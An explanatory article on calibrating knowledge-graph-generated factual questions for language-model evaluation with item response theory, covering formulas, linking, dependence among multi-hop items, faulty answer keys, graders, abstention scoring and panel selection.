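# Using item response theory to calibrate knowledge-graph questions that test what language models know

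## What item response theory assumes, and what a knowledge-graph question is

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a country and its capital. A program can turn any link, or any chain of links, into a question. Researchers therefore use these graphs to write factual tests for language models, and can write a new test whenever the old one leaks into training data or becomes too easy. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement. Fitting an IRT model to a table of right and wrong answers gives estimates of each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability on the same scale. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and examining bodies use it to keep scores comparable across versions of an exam. The test-takers can also be language models. In *What Makes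 Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of mathematics and commonsense questions from the answers of 5,000 models.

The difficulty of a newly drawn set of questions is unknown. Suppose an evaluator draws two sets from the same graph, and the first happens to cover capitals and film stars while the second covers minor painters and record labels. IRT measures difficulty and ability in the same unit, the logit. If every question in the first set has difficulty −1 and every question in the second has difficulty +1, a language model of ability 0.5 will answer about 82% of the first set correctly and about 38% of the second. If the evaluator gave the first set to one company's model and the second to another's, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect which questions each model happened to get.

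Purely random draws seldom differ that much. If a model's chance of success varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between its expected accuracies on two separate draws of 150 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. That is still more than the margins on many leaderboards. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) built questions around random entities from Wikidata, a public graph of roughly 118 million entities, and acknowledged that random generation makes difficulty vary between assessments. The two best models they tested, GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored 65.6% and 63.7%. They averaged over ten runs of 150 questions, which would reduce the 3.5 points to about 1.1. A larger sample does not help when the mix of topics or relations changes from one test to the next. The *Dynamic-KGQA* framework (2025) generates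 new samples as variants of one test split and checks statistically that they share a topic distribution. Samples with the same topics can still differ in how obscure the facts within each topic are.

### Facts, hops and bridge entities

A fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024), which describes a program that searches for factual errors in language models, gives the example (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and each relation is an arrow from a subject to an object.

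A hop is one fact that a test-taker must use to reach the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) assembled 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata. One is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first fact is (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and the second is (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula), so the answer is Lula. Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity, which is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. The relations must lead to one answer, so Yang and colleagues used only triples whose object is the only one or the best known. This works better for "mother" than it would for "child".

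The number of hops in a question doesn't show how a model arrives at its answer. Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine several routes, from shallow co-occurrence of words to two-step recall. The number of hops also doesn't determine how difficult the question is. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) reports no meaningful correlation between path length and success when the model QwQ-32B made 16 attempts at each of 3,675 medical questions built from graph paths. That result covers one model in one field, but it is enough to make hop count a poor substitute for measured difficulty.

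The tests are closed-book, meaning the model answers without a search engine, a supplied passage or access to the graph. If the prompt first states who sings "Superstition" and who that singer's mother is, the same question tests reading and inference instead of what the model knows, and its closed-book difficulty no longer applies.

### The response formulas

An item is one question together with its scoring rule, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives the probability of a right answer as

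P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the language model, b is the difficulty of the item and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between θ and b matters. When the two are equal, P is one half. Rearranged, the formula makes the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal to θ − b, and this log-odds gives the logit its name. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The model of ability 0.5 stands 1.5 logits above the easy items, which means odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%. It stands half a logit below the hard ones, which means odds of 0.61 to 1, or 38%.

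The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, a language model one logit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time; with a = 2 it succeeds 88% of the time. An item with a near zero hardly separates strong models from weak ones. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c for guessing:

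P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice item with four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. A model is unlikely to guess "Lula" by chance, so c should be close to zero for most open questions. But some relations have few possible objects, so a question that asks for a continent has a guessing floor even when it offers no options.

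In all three formulas, b measures how readily models fail an item, whatever the reason. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Cui and colleagues found that the roughly 1% of items with a faulty reference answer were on average 3.7 logits harder than the rest. A wrong triple in a knowledge graph would presumably inflate a question's difficulty in the same way.

Under the 1PL, simpler corrections to raw accuracy also fail if they multiply every model's score by the same factor, because harder questions reduce different models' accuracy by different proportions. Robertson and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy by the ratio of its questions' estimated difficulty to the average difficulty over all assessments. They use IRT's S-shaped curve, but estimate difficulty from page views, link counts and similar signs of popularity, along with average scores for each relation. Their correction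 does not take the model's ability into account. Under the 1PL, a move from items of difficulty −1 to items of difficulty +1 leaves a model of ability 3 with 90% of its former accuracy, a model of ability 0.5 with 46%, and a model of ability −2 with 18%.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

The 1PL depends only on θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the zero point, and the analyst has to choose it. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which compares 79 language models across 13 languages, sets the mean item difficulty to zero; another common choice is to set the mean ability to zero. The unit of the scale is also a matter of convention. In the 2PL, doubling every θ and b and halving every a gives the same predictions. This choice is easy to miss in the 1PL because a is fixed at 1.

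If an evaluator fits the 1PL to each of the two unequal draws separately, setting mean difficulty to zero both times, the same language model will get an ability of 1.5 from the easy draw and −0.5 from the hard one. The fit only converts the two raw accuracies to logits. Putting the draws on one scale requires something that connects them, such as items or models common to both. Psychometricians call this step linking.

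Fitting everything in a single run does not guarantee the connection either. Zhang and colleagues had two pools of questions with no item in common, one about local culture and one free of it, and they gave each model a separate ability for each pool and language. Adding a constant to all abilities and difficulties in one pool, and shifting those in the other to keep the overall mean at zero, changes no prediction. The level of one pool relative to the other is therefore undetermined. This does not affect their conclusions, which are based on ability in the local language minus ability in English within the same pool, so the constant cancels.

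IRT adds little when every model answers the same questions. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.996 between estimated ability and raw accuracy within a subset. The reason to use IRT is to compare results across different sets of questions.

### How precise an ability estimate is

An item reveals most about a model's ability when the outcome is most uncertain. Under the 1PL its information is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when ability equals difficulty; under the 2PL it is a²P(1 − P). Guessing lowers it further. The information of a test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one over the square root of that sum:

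SE(θ) = 1 / √(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

For the model of ability 0.5, 150 items of difficulty 0.5 give a standard error of 0.16 logits, and 150 items of difficulty −1 give 0.21. To reach 0.10, the evaluator needs 400 items of difficulty 0.5 or about 670 of difficulty −1. A graph can supply either number with almost no effort. However, the formula assumes that the difficulties are known exactly and that each answer is independent evidence, and questions from a graph may violate the second assumption.

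### Local independence and unidimensionality

Local independence means that, among language models of equal ability, a correct answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another. Formally, the probability of a whole string of answers x₁, …, xₙ factorises into one term per item:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = ∏ⱼ Pⱼ^xⱼ · (1 − Pⱼ)^(1 − xⱼ)

where Pⱼ is the probability of a right answer to item j at ability θ. The assumption leaves room for items to correlate across the whole panel, the set of language models whose answers supply the difficulty estimates. Strong models tend to get both of two items right and weak models neither. The covariance of two items is the covariance of their success probabilities as ability varies, plus the average covariance that remains at fixed ability. Local independence sets the remainder to zero.

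Unidimensionality means that θ is a single number. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* distinguishes the psychological sense of the term, that all the items measure one thing, from the mathematical sense, that one latent variable is enough to account for the associations between items. The mathematical sense is weaker and is the only one that a table of answers can support.

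Given local independence, an evaluator who treats a percentage score as a complete summary of what a test reveals about a model still assumes a single ability and equal discriminations. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose two answer strings are identical except that one has item j right and item k wrong, while the other has the reverse. Their totals are equal, so if the total holds all the information about ability, the ratio of the two strings' probabilities cannot depend on θ. Under local independence, that ratio equals the odds of success on j divided by the odds of success on k. The log-odds of any two items must then differ by the same amount at every ability, which is the 1PL model. A percentage can still serve as a record of one test without these assumptions.

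Graph questions can violate the factorisation because they share facts. "What is the name of Stevie Wonder's mother?" uses the same triple as the second hop of the "Superstition" question. Suppose language models of equal ability each have an even chance of answering either question correctly. If their answers were independent, 25% of the models would get both right. But if every model can identify the singer, both answers depend on the one stored fact about the mother, and the share approaches 50%. The pair then provides only as much information as a single item, but is counted as two in the sum. On a test made up entirely of such pairs, the true standard error would be √2 times the calculated one, or about 41% larger.

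One can also describe this pattern as an extra dimension. The log-odds for both questions then become θ + η − b, where η is high for language models that have stored the fact about the mother and low for the others. The two answers are independent again when both θ and η are fixed, but not when only θ is. Truong and colleagues write the general version, which replaces the single ability with several and gives every item a separate weight on each. With enough added dimensions, any table of answers satisfies local independence, so the assumption rules anything out only once the number of dimensions is settled. Here, IRT requires independence given one number. Tests of independence are used to find departures from this among small groups of related items, and tests of dimension are used to find them across broad groups.

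No real test meets that demand exactly. Junker (1993), in *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models*, calls a test strictly unidimensional if local independence holds for a single latent variable and the chance of success on each item rises with that variable. *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach with Applications to Unidimensionality Assessment* presents William Stout's 1990 argument for a weaker condition, essential independence. It requires only that the covariances between items at fixed ability shrink to zero on average as the test grows longer. A test that meets this condition with one latent variable is essentially unidimensional, meaning that it measures one dominant ability and some minor ones.

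The weaker condition helps distinguish two kinds of dependence among graph questions, which the following hypothetical figures illustrate. Suppose 300 items fall into 100 groups of three, each group built on one fact. Only 300 of the 44,850 pairs of items are then dependent, or 0.7%, and the share falls as the evaluator adds new groups. If instead a fifth of all items pass through one hub, such as the United States, about 4% of pairs are related, and the share stays there however long the test becomes. Small groups can therefore leave the meaning of θ intact where a hub may not, but they still make the estimate of θ less precise than the formula implies. If answers within each group of three correlate at 0.3 when ability is fixed, the variance of the total score is 1.6 times what the formula implies, and lengthening the test does not reduce that ratio.

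The practical effect of minor dimensions varies. *Exploring the Robustness of a Unidimensional Item Response Theory Model*, a study of school mathematics tests, warns that unmodelled dimensions can distort parameters and inflate reliability, but in its own data, adding the minor dimensions to the model barely changed the estimates. The label "essentially unidimensional" can also be applied loosely. *Injection Drug Use Quality of Life scale (IDUQOL)*, a validation of a 21-item health questionnaire, applies it to a scale whose first factor explained 30.5% of the variance in responses.

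### What "factual ability" could mean

On a cautious reading, θ is a language model's tendency to give correct closed-book answers to questions that a stated procedure draws from a stated graph. A bolder reading treats θ as a property of the model that causes those answers. Facts may fall in a single order of difficulty, from common to rare, with language models differing mainly in how far towards the rare end they reach. One reason to expect this is that well-known entities appear more often in training text, a premise on which Robertson and colleagues base their difficulty estimates.

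Models' training data also differ in kind, which counts against a single ordering. Zhang and colleagues found that asking culture-neutral questions in the local language instead of English lowered estimated ability by 0.79 logits on average. A wrong answer can therefore reflect a weak command of the language even when the model has learned the fact. After subtracting that handicap, they found that Chinese-built models gained 0.70 logits more than other models from answering Chinese cultural questions in Chinese. Two models with equal scores on a mixed test could differ widely on its questions about China.

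The scoring rule also affects what θ measures. KGHaluBench gives a model one point out of three for declining to answer, so an ability estimated from its scores would reflect both how much the model knows and how readily it declines. GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini declined 0.4%, yet their adjusted accuracies were similar, at 49.6% and 48.1%.

Where the assumptions hold well enough, a common scale supports claims that raw accuracy cannot. Suppose model A answers 82% of 150 questions of difficulty −1 correctly, and model B, tested months later, answers 60% of 150 different questions of difficulty +1 correctly. A has the much higher percentage, but on the common scale its ability is 0.52 and B's is 1.41. B therefore leads by 0.89 logits, with a standard error of 0.27 if the difficulties are known exactly. The scale also predicts that A would have answered about 38%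 of B's questions correctly. It does not show which facts either model knows, and because its zero is arbitrary, it cannot be used to say that one model is twice as able as another.

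## Generating questions from the graph and checking them before use

A wrong answer key makes an item look hard, as with the faulty GSM8K questions, and IRT cannot correct for it. The evaluator therefore has to find such items before collecting the panel's answers.

Making a question from the graph takes about six steps. A program chooses an entity, such as Marie Antoinette, and looks up the graph's facts about her. It drops relations that make poor questions, such as "image", and keeps others, such as "mother". For a multi-hop question, it then samples a path, such as the one from Marie Antoinette to her mother, Maria Theresa, to Vienna, where Maria Theresa died. A template or a language model turns the path into a question that doesn't name the bridge entity, Maria Theresa: "In which city did Marie Antoinette's mother die?" The program stores the accepted answers, "Vienna" and perhaps "Wien".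 Finally, a person, a database query or another language model checks the item. The facts in this example come from a longer chain in *MuSiQue*, a set of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021).

If θ is a model's tendency to answer questions that a specified procedure draws from a specified graph, each of these choices helps define θ. For instance, an evaluator who filters out birth dates no longer measures knowledge of birth dates.

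### Three generators and their audits

For KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues draw random batches of Wikidata entities, keep those of listed types, and take the rarer types first so that people do not crowd out paintings. They skip any entity that has fewer than three usable facts or lacks any of the statistics they use to estimate popularity. One of these is the length of the entity's Wikipedia page, so the draw presumably covers far fewer entities than the graph contains. They prompt the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three randomly chosen facts. The published example covers the occupation, place of birth and children of Robin Williams (1951–2014). The dates distinguish him from other people with the same name; for entities other than people, the prompt includes the type instead.

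These are three one-hop questions about one entity. A first filter compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description and scores all three facts zero if the response seems to describe something else. An evaluator who entered the three results as separate items would therefore add a shared-fact group whose members often fail together.

The human validation of KGHaluBench tested this grader against 900 judgements by nine participants. The grader agreed with them in 79.19% of cases on whether a response described the right entity, and in 87.74% on whether it stated a given fact. Neither percentage measures how many of the questions were sound. The 79.19% is for the strictest setting, which rejects 27% of the responses that people accepted. A looser setting rejects only 5% of them, but about a third of the responses it accepts describe the wrong entity. Robertson and colleagues would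 rather accept too many responses than too few, because a response about the wrong entity should score poorly when its facts are checked later.

*KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) builds a new graph for each topic. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, has GPT-4o-mini write a description from them and extract triples from the description, and discards triples that clash with Wikidata's entity types or with the descriptions. It repeats this for each new entity up to a set distance from the topic. GPT-4o-mini then receives a path through the graph and writes a question with one right option and three wrong ones. The same model checks each item and keeps it only if it is grammatical, on topic and supported by the evidence, with a single right answer and distinct options.

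*KNIGHT* sets its difficulty levels by path length and abstraction, not by estimating difficulty from a panel's answers, although its subtitle includes the phrase "adaptive hardness calibration". All six language models in the study scored lower at Level 3 than at Level 1. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 93% to 86% in history. The levels therefore differ in average difficulty, but the difficulty of any one item is still unknown.

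Experts audited 100 *KNIGHT* items for each of three subjects at both levels. Per 100 items, they flagged 1 to 3 for lacking a single right answer and 4 to 6 because the answer did not follow from the evidence. For questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote without any sources, the counts were 10 to 16 and 19 to 28. Using a graph also made some questions stray from the topic. This affected 28 to 42 of every 100 Level 3 items without the validator and 3 to 9 with it. The experts judged each item beside its evidence, which can clarify an ambiguous question. Closed-book tests omit that evidence, so the fault rate there is probably higher.

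*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikipedia sentences that carry a citation. A language model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, checks it against the cited page and converts it into a small graph. Hiding one node of that graph gives a single-hop question. For a two-hop question, *IRB* joins the graph to a second one in which the hidden node is visible. The model being tested must then work out the shared node before it can reach the answer. *IRB* also makes false-premise questions by changing a detail such as a surname or a date, so the right response is to reject the question.

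*IRB* counts hops by the number of hidden nodes rather than the number of facts. One of its single-hop questions identifies a football coach by team, years in charge and a record of 62 wins, 35 losses and 18 draws. This description uses several triples, although a model might need only one or two of them to answer.

The program produced 1,838 questions from 2,000 recent articles in 16 hours for about $18, and Do and colleagues kept a sample of 1,000. Two annotators checked each of 200 questions and passed 94.5% of them. Of the rest, ten were malformed and one had an invalid answer. But only 6.2% of the 1,000 questions are multi-hop, so a random sample of 200 would include about 12. Even if all 12 were sound, the true fault rate among multi-hop questions could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level.

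### When a two-hop question does not need two hops

IRT can estimate the difficulty of a two-hop item even when models reach the answer by a shortcut. But a right answer would then not be evidence that the model knows both facts, and the estimate would depend on a shortcut that only some models have learned.

Some relations have so few possible answers that a model can guess. For example, it can guess the blood type of a novelist's father without knowing who he was. Other questions require only one hop. The name "University of Washington" suggests the country, so a model asked for the national anthem of that university's country only needs to know the American anthem. The accompanying passages can also make the first hop unnecessary. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The passages mention only one person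 known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

The first and last entities may also occur together so often in text that a model links them directly. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The question is meant to make a model use her birth year, 1984, but a model could answer "the United States" just by associating her with that country. By the paper's analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were prone to shortcuts.

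Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) state a formal requirement in *XHotpotQA*, a multilingual question set. Let q be the question, a the answer and S* the set of facts meant to support it. A chain of k stages uses blocks of facts E₁, …, Eₖ from S* to reach conclusions z₁, …, zₖ:

(q, E₁) ⊢ z₁

(q, z₁, …, zₕ₋₁, Eₕ) ⊢ zₕ for h = 2, …, k

zₖ ⊨ a

Here ⊢ means "allows one to infer" and ⊨ means "entails". Let k* be the smallest number of stages in any valid chain. A subset of S* is predecessor-closed if it contains every fact that its members depend on. The item is strictly multi-hop if k* ≥ 2 and no proper predecessor-closed subset of S* entails a.

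For "In which city did Marie Antoinette's mother die?", the proper predecessor-closed subsets are the empty set and the set containing only the fact that her mother was Maria Theresa. The subset condition therefore requires that neither the question alone nor the question plus that fact gives the answer. It does not cover the fact about Maria Theresa's death alone, because that subset lacks the fact's predecessor. The condition k* ≥ 2 does, because a route through one fact would make k* equal to 1. The definition works only if ⊢ means a single step of inference. Otherwise both facts could go into one block, and every item would have k* = 1.

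*MuSiQue* contains an earlier and more practical version. Trivedi and colleagues split a question into steps and require, for every step i that depends on an earlier step j,

M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked) ≠ aᵢ

where M is a strong question-answering model, qᵢ is the question at step i and aⱼ is the answer to step j. If M can say where "[masked]" died, the step does not depend on knowing who the person was. Only 26.5% of candidate second questions survived this filter. The reasoning behind it is that a model with probability p of getting each step right completes k steps with probability at most pᵏ, while a shortcut through the last step works with some probability r whatever the length of the chain. At p = 0.8, a shortcut with r = 0.5 is worse than the honest route over two hops (0.64) and better than it over four (0.41).

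For reading tests, Trivedi and colleagues also require that M fail each step when it has no passage to read. A closed-book evaluator has to drop this condition, because the test measures whether a model can answer without a passage. Barati and colleagues' practical check is to remove one block of facts from the supplied text and see whether a right answer turns wrong. This check is also limited, because an evaluator cannot remove a fact from a model's memory, and a model that already knows the fact will answer correctly with or without the text. An evaluator can still put the masked questions closed-book to models outside the panel.

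The formal definition also says nothing about association. The Olympics question meets it, because neither fact alone entails the answer, yet a model may still answer from the link between Johansson and the United States. Yang, Kassner and colleagues deal with this when they choose the facts. They exclude:

- pairs of relations whose first and last entities people are likely to mention together, such as a novel and the creator of its main character;
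- items whose first entity also has a popular direct link to the answer, as with Johansson's country of birth;
- bridge entities that are obvious from a name;
- relations with several objects, such as "children", and facts with more than one answer.

They then search about 4.8 billion documents and drop every item whose first and last entities appear in the same document under any of their names.

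This leaves 7,232 of roughly 100,000 candidates. The bridge entity is a year in 96% of those, most often a person's birth year, which leads to that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. An evaluator who applied the filter to a general test of factual knowledge would end up with a test about dates. A less drastic option is to keep the other items, mark them as open to shortcuts, and draw no conclusions about hops from them.

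### Wrong keys, missing facts and ambiguous names

Errors in answer keys are common. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 graph-based datasets and found 57% correct on average. The share ranged from 20% for MetaQA to 98.67% for FreeBaseQA. It was 45% for *Dynamic-KGQA*, the framework that matches topics across samples. Most of the samples held only 60 questions, so that 45% could be off by about 13 points either way.

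Some answer keys list only one of several correct answers. One *Dynamic-KGQA* question asks about an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, and its only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan. A key can also become incomplete when a question written for a reading test is used without its passage. The *MuSiQue* chain about Marie Antoinette ends by asking when Napoleon occupied Vienna. The listed answer is 1805, but he occupied it again in 1809. The passage can show which occasion the question means, but in a closed-book test a model that answers "1809" is right and gets no credit. Asking when Napoleon first occupied Vienna fixes the problem.

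Counting a relation's objects in the graph does not prove that a question has only one answer, because the graph may be missing triples. KGQAGen, a generator by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, has a language model write a database query with each question and accepts the item if the query returns the stated answer. They found 96% of 300 sampled items accurate. This check catches answer keys that disagree with the graph, but not errors in the graph itself or questions whose meaning differs from the query's. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025), human annotators compare the question with the query and mark a mismatch if the wording omits, adds or changes a relation, entity, direction or condition in a way likely to alter the result.

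Facts also go out of date. One question in the same audit is who is president of Peru "now", and its answer key is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Putting a date in the question ("Who was president of Peru on 1 June 2012?") keeps the answer correct. It also changes the item, since a model may know the current president but not the one in 2012. *IRB* instead rewrites some dates in relative form, such as "9 months ago", so its prompts have to include the reference date, 29 September 2025.

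Errors seem to concentrate among obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of them from Wikidata. In the three most obscure tiers, about 12% of the Wikidata questions used a name that fitted more than one entity. Among candidate questions covering more varied kinds of fact, 33% to 46% failed an independent check against the web, though some of those failures may be due to thin web coverage rather than a wrong triple. Keeping the doubtful questions in an IRT calibration makes obscure facts look harder than they are when the answer keys are wrong, but dropping them removes many of the hardest questions from the test.

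Li handles ambiguous names by adding an identifying detail, such as a year or country, from a graph field other than the answer. A later automated audit still flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions. Removing them changed the results for individual leading models by less than 5%, which is reassuring for total scores. Faulty questions are a greater concern for IRT because each has its own difficulty estimate, which an evaluator may reuse in later tests.

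Longer paths are more likely to include a wrong fact. If 5% of facts are wrong, independently of one another, about 10% of two-hop questions and 19% of four-hop questions contain at least one. For *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) had annotators verify every step of 1,172 four-hop candidates. The annotators corrected some and kept 967. The work took about 300 hours, or 15 minutes per candidate. For the separate training set, Gu and colleagues discarded any question that at least two of four small models answered correctly. This filter removes easy questions but does not screen out wrong answer keys.

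### Graders and abstentions

A sound item can still produce a wrong entry in the response matrix if the grader rejects a correct answer. The audit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues includes a question about what the Australian dollar is called. Its key is "AUD", so exact text matching would mark "Australian dollar" wrong. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a question whose key, from Wikidata, is the range 112 to 158 days, while the matching Wikipedia article gives 131. A grader that checks whether a number lies in the range would accept 131, but one that compares text would not.

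Question format can greatly affect accuracy. On the *Omanic* questions, GPT-5.4 with written reasoning chose the right option 70.8% of the time, but its free answers matched the key exactly only 27.1% of the time. Guessing among four options explains part of the difference, and strict matching probably explains some of the rest. The two versions of each question should therefore count as separate items with separate difficulties.

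Grader errors also change the response curve. If a grader rejects a share s of right answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, the observed chance of a 1 becomes

P_observed = g + (1 − s − g) · P

where P is the true chance of a right answer. The false acceptances act like guessing. The false rejections put a ceiling on the curve, which none of the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models allows for. With s = 0.1 and g = 0, a model that always answers correctly scores 90%, and the 1PL places it only 2.2 logits above the items' difficulty. Short answers seem to keep such errors low. Li estimates that the language model that grades his questions errs in 0.1% to 0.2% of cases, far less than the 12% disagreement over single facts in KGHaluBench's long responses.

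Scoring needs a separate rule for abstentions. Li gives a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often loses credit for facts it could have stated. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on his questions and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, and he attributes the drop mostly to more frequent refusals. KGHaluBench gives one point out of three for declining, so declining raises a model's expected score whenever it would otherwise get fewer than one of the three facts right on average.

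Scoring refusals as 0 is usually better than treating them as missing data. If a model knows 50 of 100 answers, declines 40 questions and gets the other 10 wrong, leaving out the refusals raises its accuracy to 83%, because it declined only questions it would have failed. For a test of what models know, the most defensible rule is to instruct every model to give its best guess, score any remaining refusals as 0, and record whether each answer was right, wrong or declined so that others can rescore the results.

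False-premise questions belong on a separate scale from ordinary ones, because a single ability estimate would mix a model's knowledge with its readiness to object. Without retrieved documents, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Scout detected the most false premises in *IRB*, at 39.5% and 31%. According to Do and colleagues, this is because both models tend to call any question a false-premise question.

### The record for each item

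The evaluator should store how each item came about, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the wording. Amanlou and colleagues save the starting entity, the path, its length and its direction with every question, and Gu and colleagues save each sub-question and intermediate answer. For IRT, the record needs:

- the facts, as triples with the graph's own identifiers, since names are ambiguous;
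- all entities, including bridge entities that the wording leaves out;
- the relations and the template, because items with the same template may share a misreading;
- the number of hops, with the results of any shortcut checks;
- the date of the graph, the accepted answers and the version of the grader.

If the evaluator later corrects a question's accepted answers, it becomes a new item, because the old difficulty was based on how often models matched the old answers.

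The facts can go into a table with one row per item and one column per fact. The example below uses three facts: F1 is (Marie Antoinette, mother, Maria Theresa), F2 is (Maria Theresa, place of death, Vienna) and F3 is (Vienna, year of first occupation by Napoleon, 1805). A 1 means the intended route to the item's answer uses that fact.

| Item | Question | Answer | F1 | F2 | F3 | Hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
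| 1 | Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? | Maria Theresa | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | In which city did Maria Theresa die? | Vienna | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | In which city did Marie Antoinette's mother die? | Vienna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | In what year did Napoleon first occupy the city where Maria Theresa died? | 1805 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | In what year did Napoleon first occupy the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died? | 1805 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

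Four of the five items use F2, so one wrong triple about Maria Theresa's death could make four answer keys wrong. Eight of the ten pairs of items share at least one fact. The other two pairs, items 1 and 2 and items 1 and 4, share no fact but both involve Maria Theresa, so the record needs to include entities as well as facts. Trivedi and colleagues limit such overlap by using each bridge entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions and each single-hop question in at most 100, but these caps still allow large groups of questions that share a fact.

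The 1s in the table show only the intended route. Vienna was also Marie Antoinette's birthplace, so a model could answer item 3 correctly by associating her with the city, without knowing who her mother was. Item 3 would therefore fail Yang, Kassner and colleagues' rule against direct links, and its record should include that failure next to the hop count of 2.

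## Collecting answers and estimating difficulty

To calibrate the items, the evaluator asks a panel of language models each question and records the results in the response matrix. An item's estimated difficulty depends mainly on its own column in the matrix. With 30 models, that column has only 30 answers, no matter how many questions the graph can supply.

### Choosing the panel

A panel needs weak, middling and strong models, because an item's difficulty is hard to estimate if nearly every model passes it or nearly every model fails it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For the benchmarks that did not test agents, they used only 12 models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They ranked the candidates using a public leaderboard, divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals,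 took one model from each and added a few from the top and bottom. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, had about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A panel like that could calibrate questions about capitals, but all its models would probably fail questions about minor painters.

The number of models can also overstate the evidence. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, calibrated MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on 1,000 models from a public leaderboard. Those 1,000 come down to 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Fine-tuning presumably changes a model's manner of answering more than its stock of obscure facts, so fine-tunes of one base model will tend to know and lack the same ones. The usual correction for clustered samples gives an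 effective panel size of

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between relatives' answers to an item once ability is fixed. For 1,000 models in 50 families of 20, N_eff is 345 if ρ is 0.1, and 95 if ρ is 0.5. Exact copies have a ρ of 1 and count as one model.

Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item difficulties. When they split the panel at random into halves of 500, the difficulties estimated from each half correlated at 0.992. But random halves contain fine-tunes of the same base models, so the gaps in a popular base model's knowledge affect both halves alike. Keeping all models with the same base model in the same half would be a stricter test.

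Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new ones every quarter. They base this on how well the answers expose faulty questions, not on how precisely difficulty can be estimated, but the advice on organisations should apply to both. For graph questions, it seems sensible to include one or two models from each available base model before adding more fine-tunes.

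### Prompts, reasoning and repeated runs

Each row of the matrix represents a model under particular settings. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, studied coding agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. With one company's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%. Among the models and scaffolds that appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold 14% and the pairing 5%. Closed-book questions leave less room for such effects, but the prompt and the reasoning setting could still favour some models over others.

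The evaluator should therefore fix the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the reasoning setting and the length limit. A model tested both with and without written reasoning gives two rows, but these are as closely related as two fine-tunes of the same model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected one answer per item from 192 models at temperature zero, which minimises randomness, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. That limit could cut off a reasoning model before it reached its answer, and the matrix would then mark a fact the model knows as unknown.

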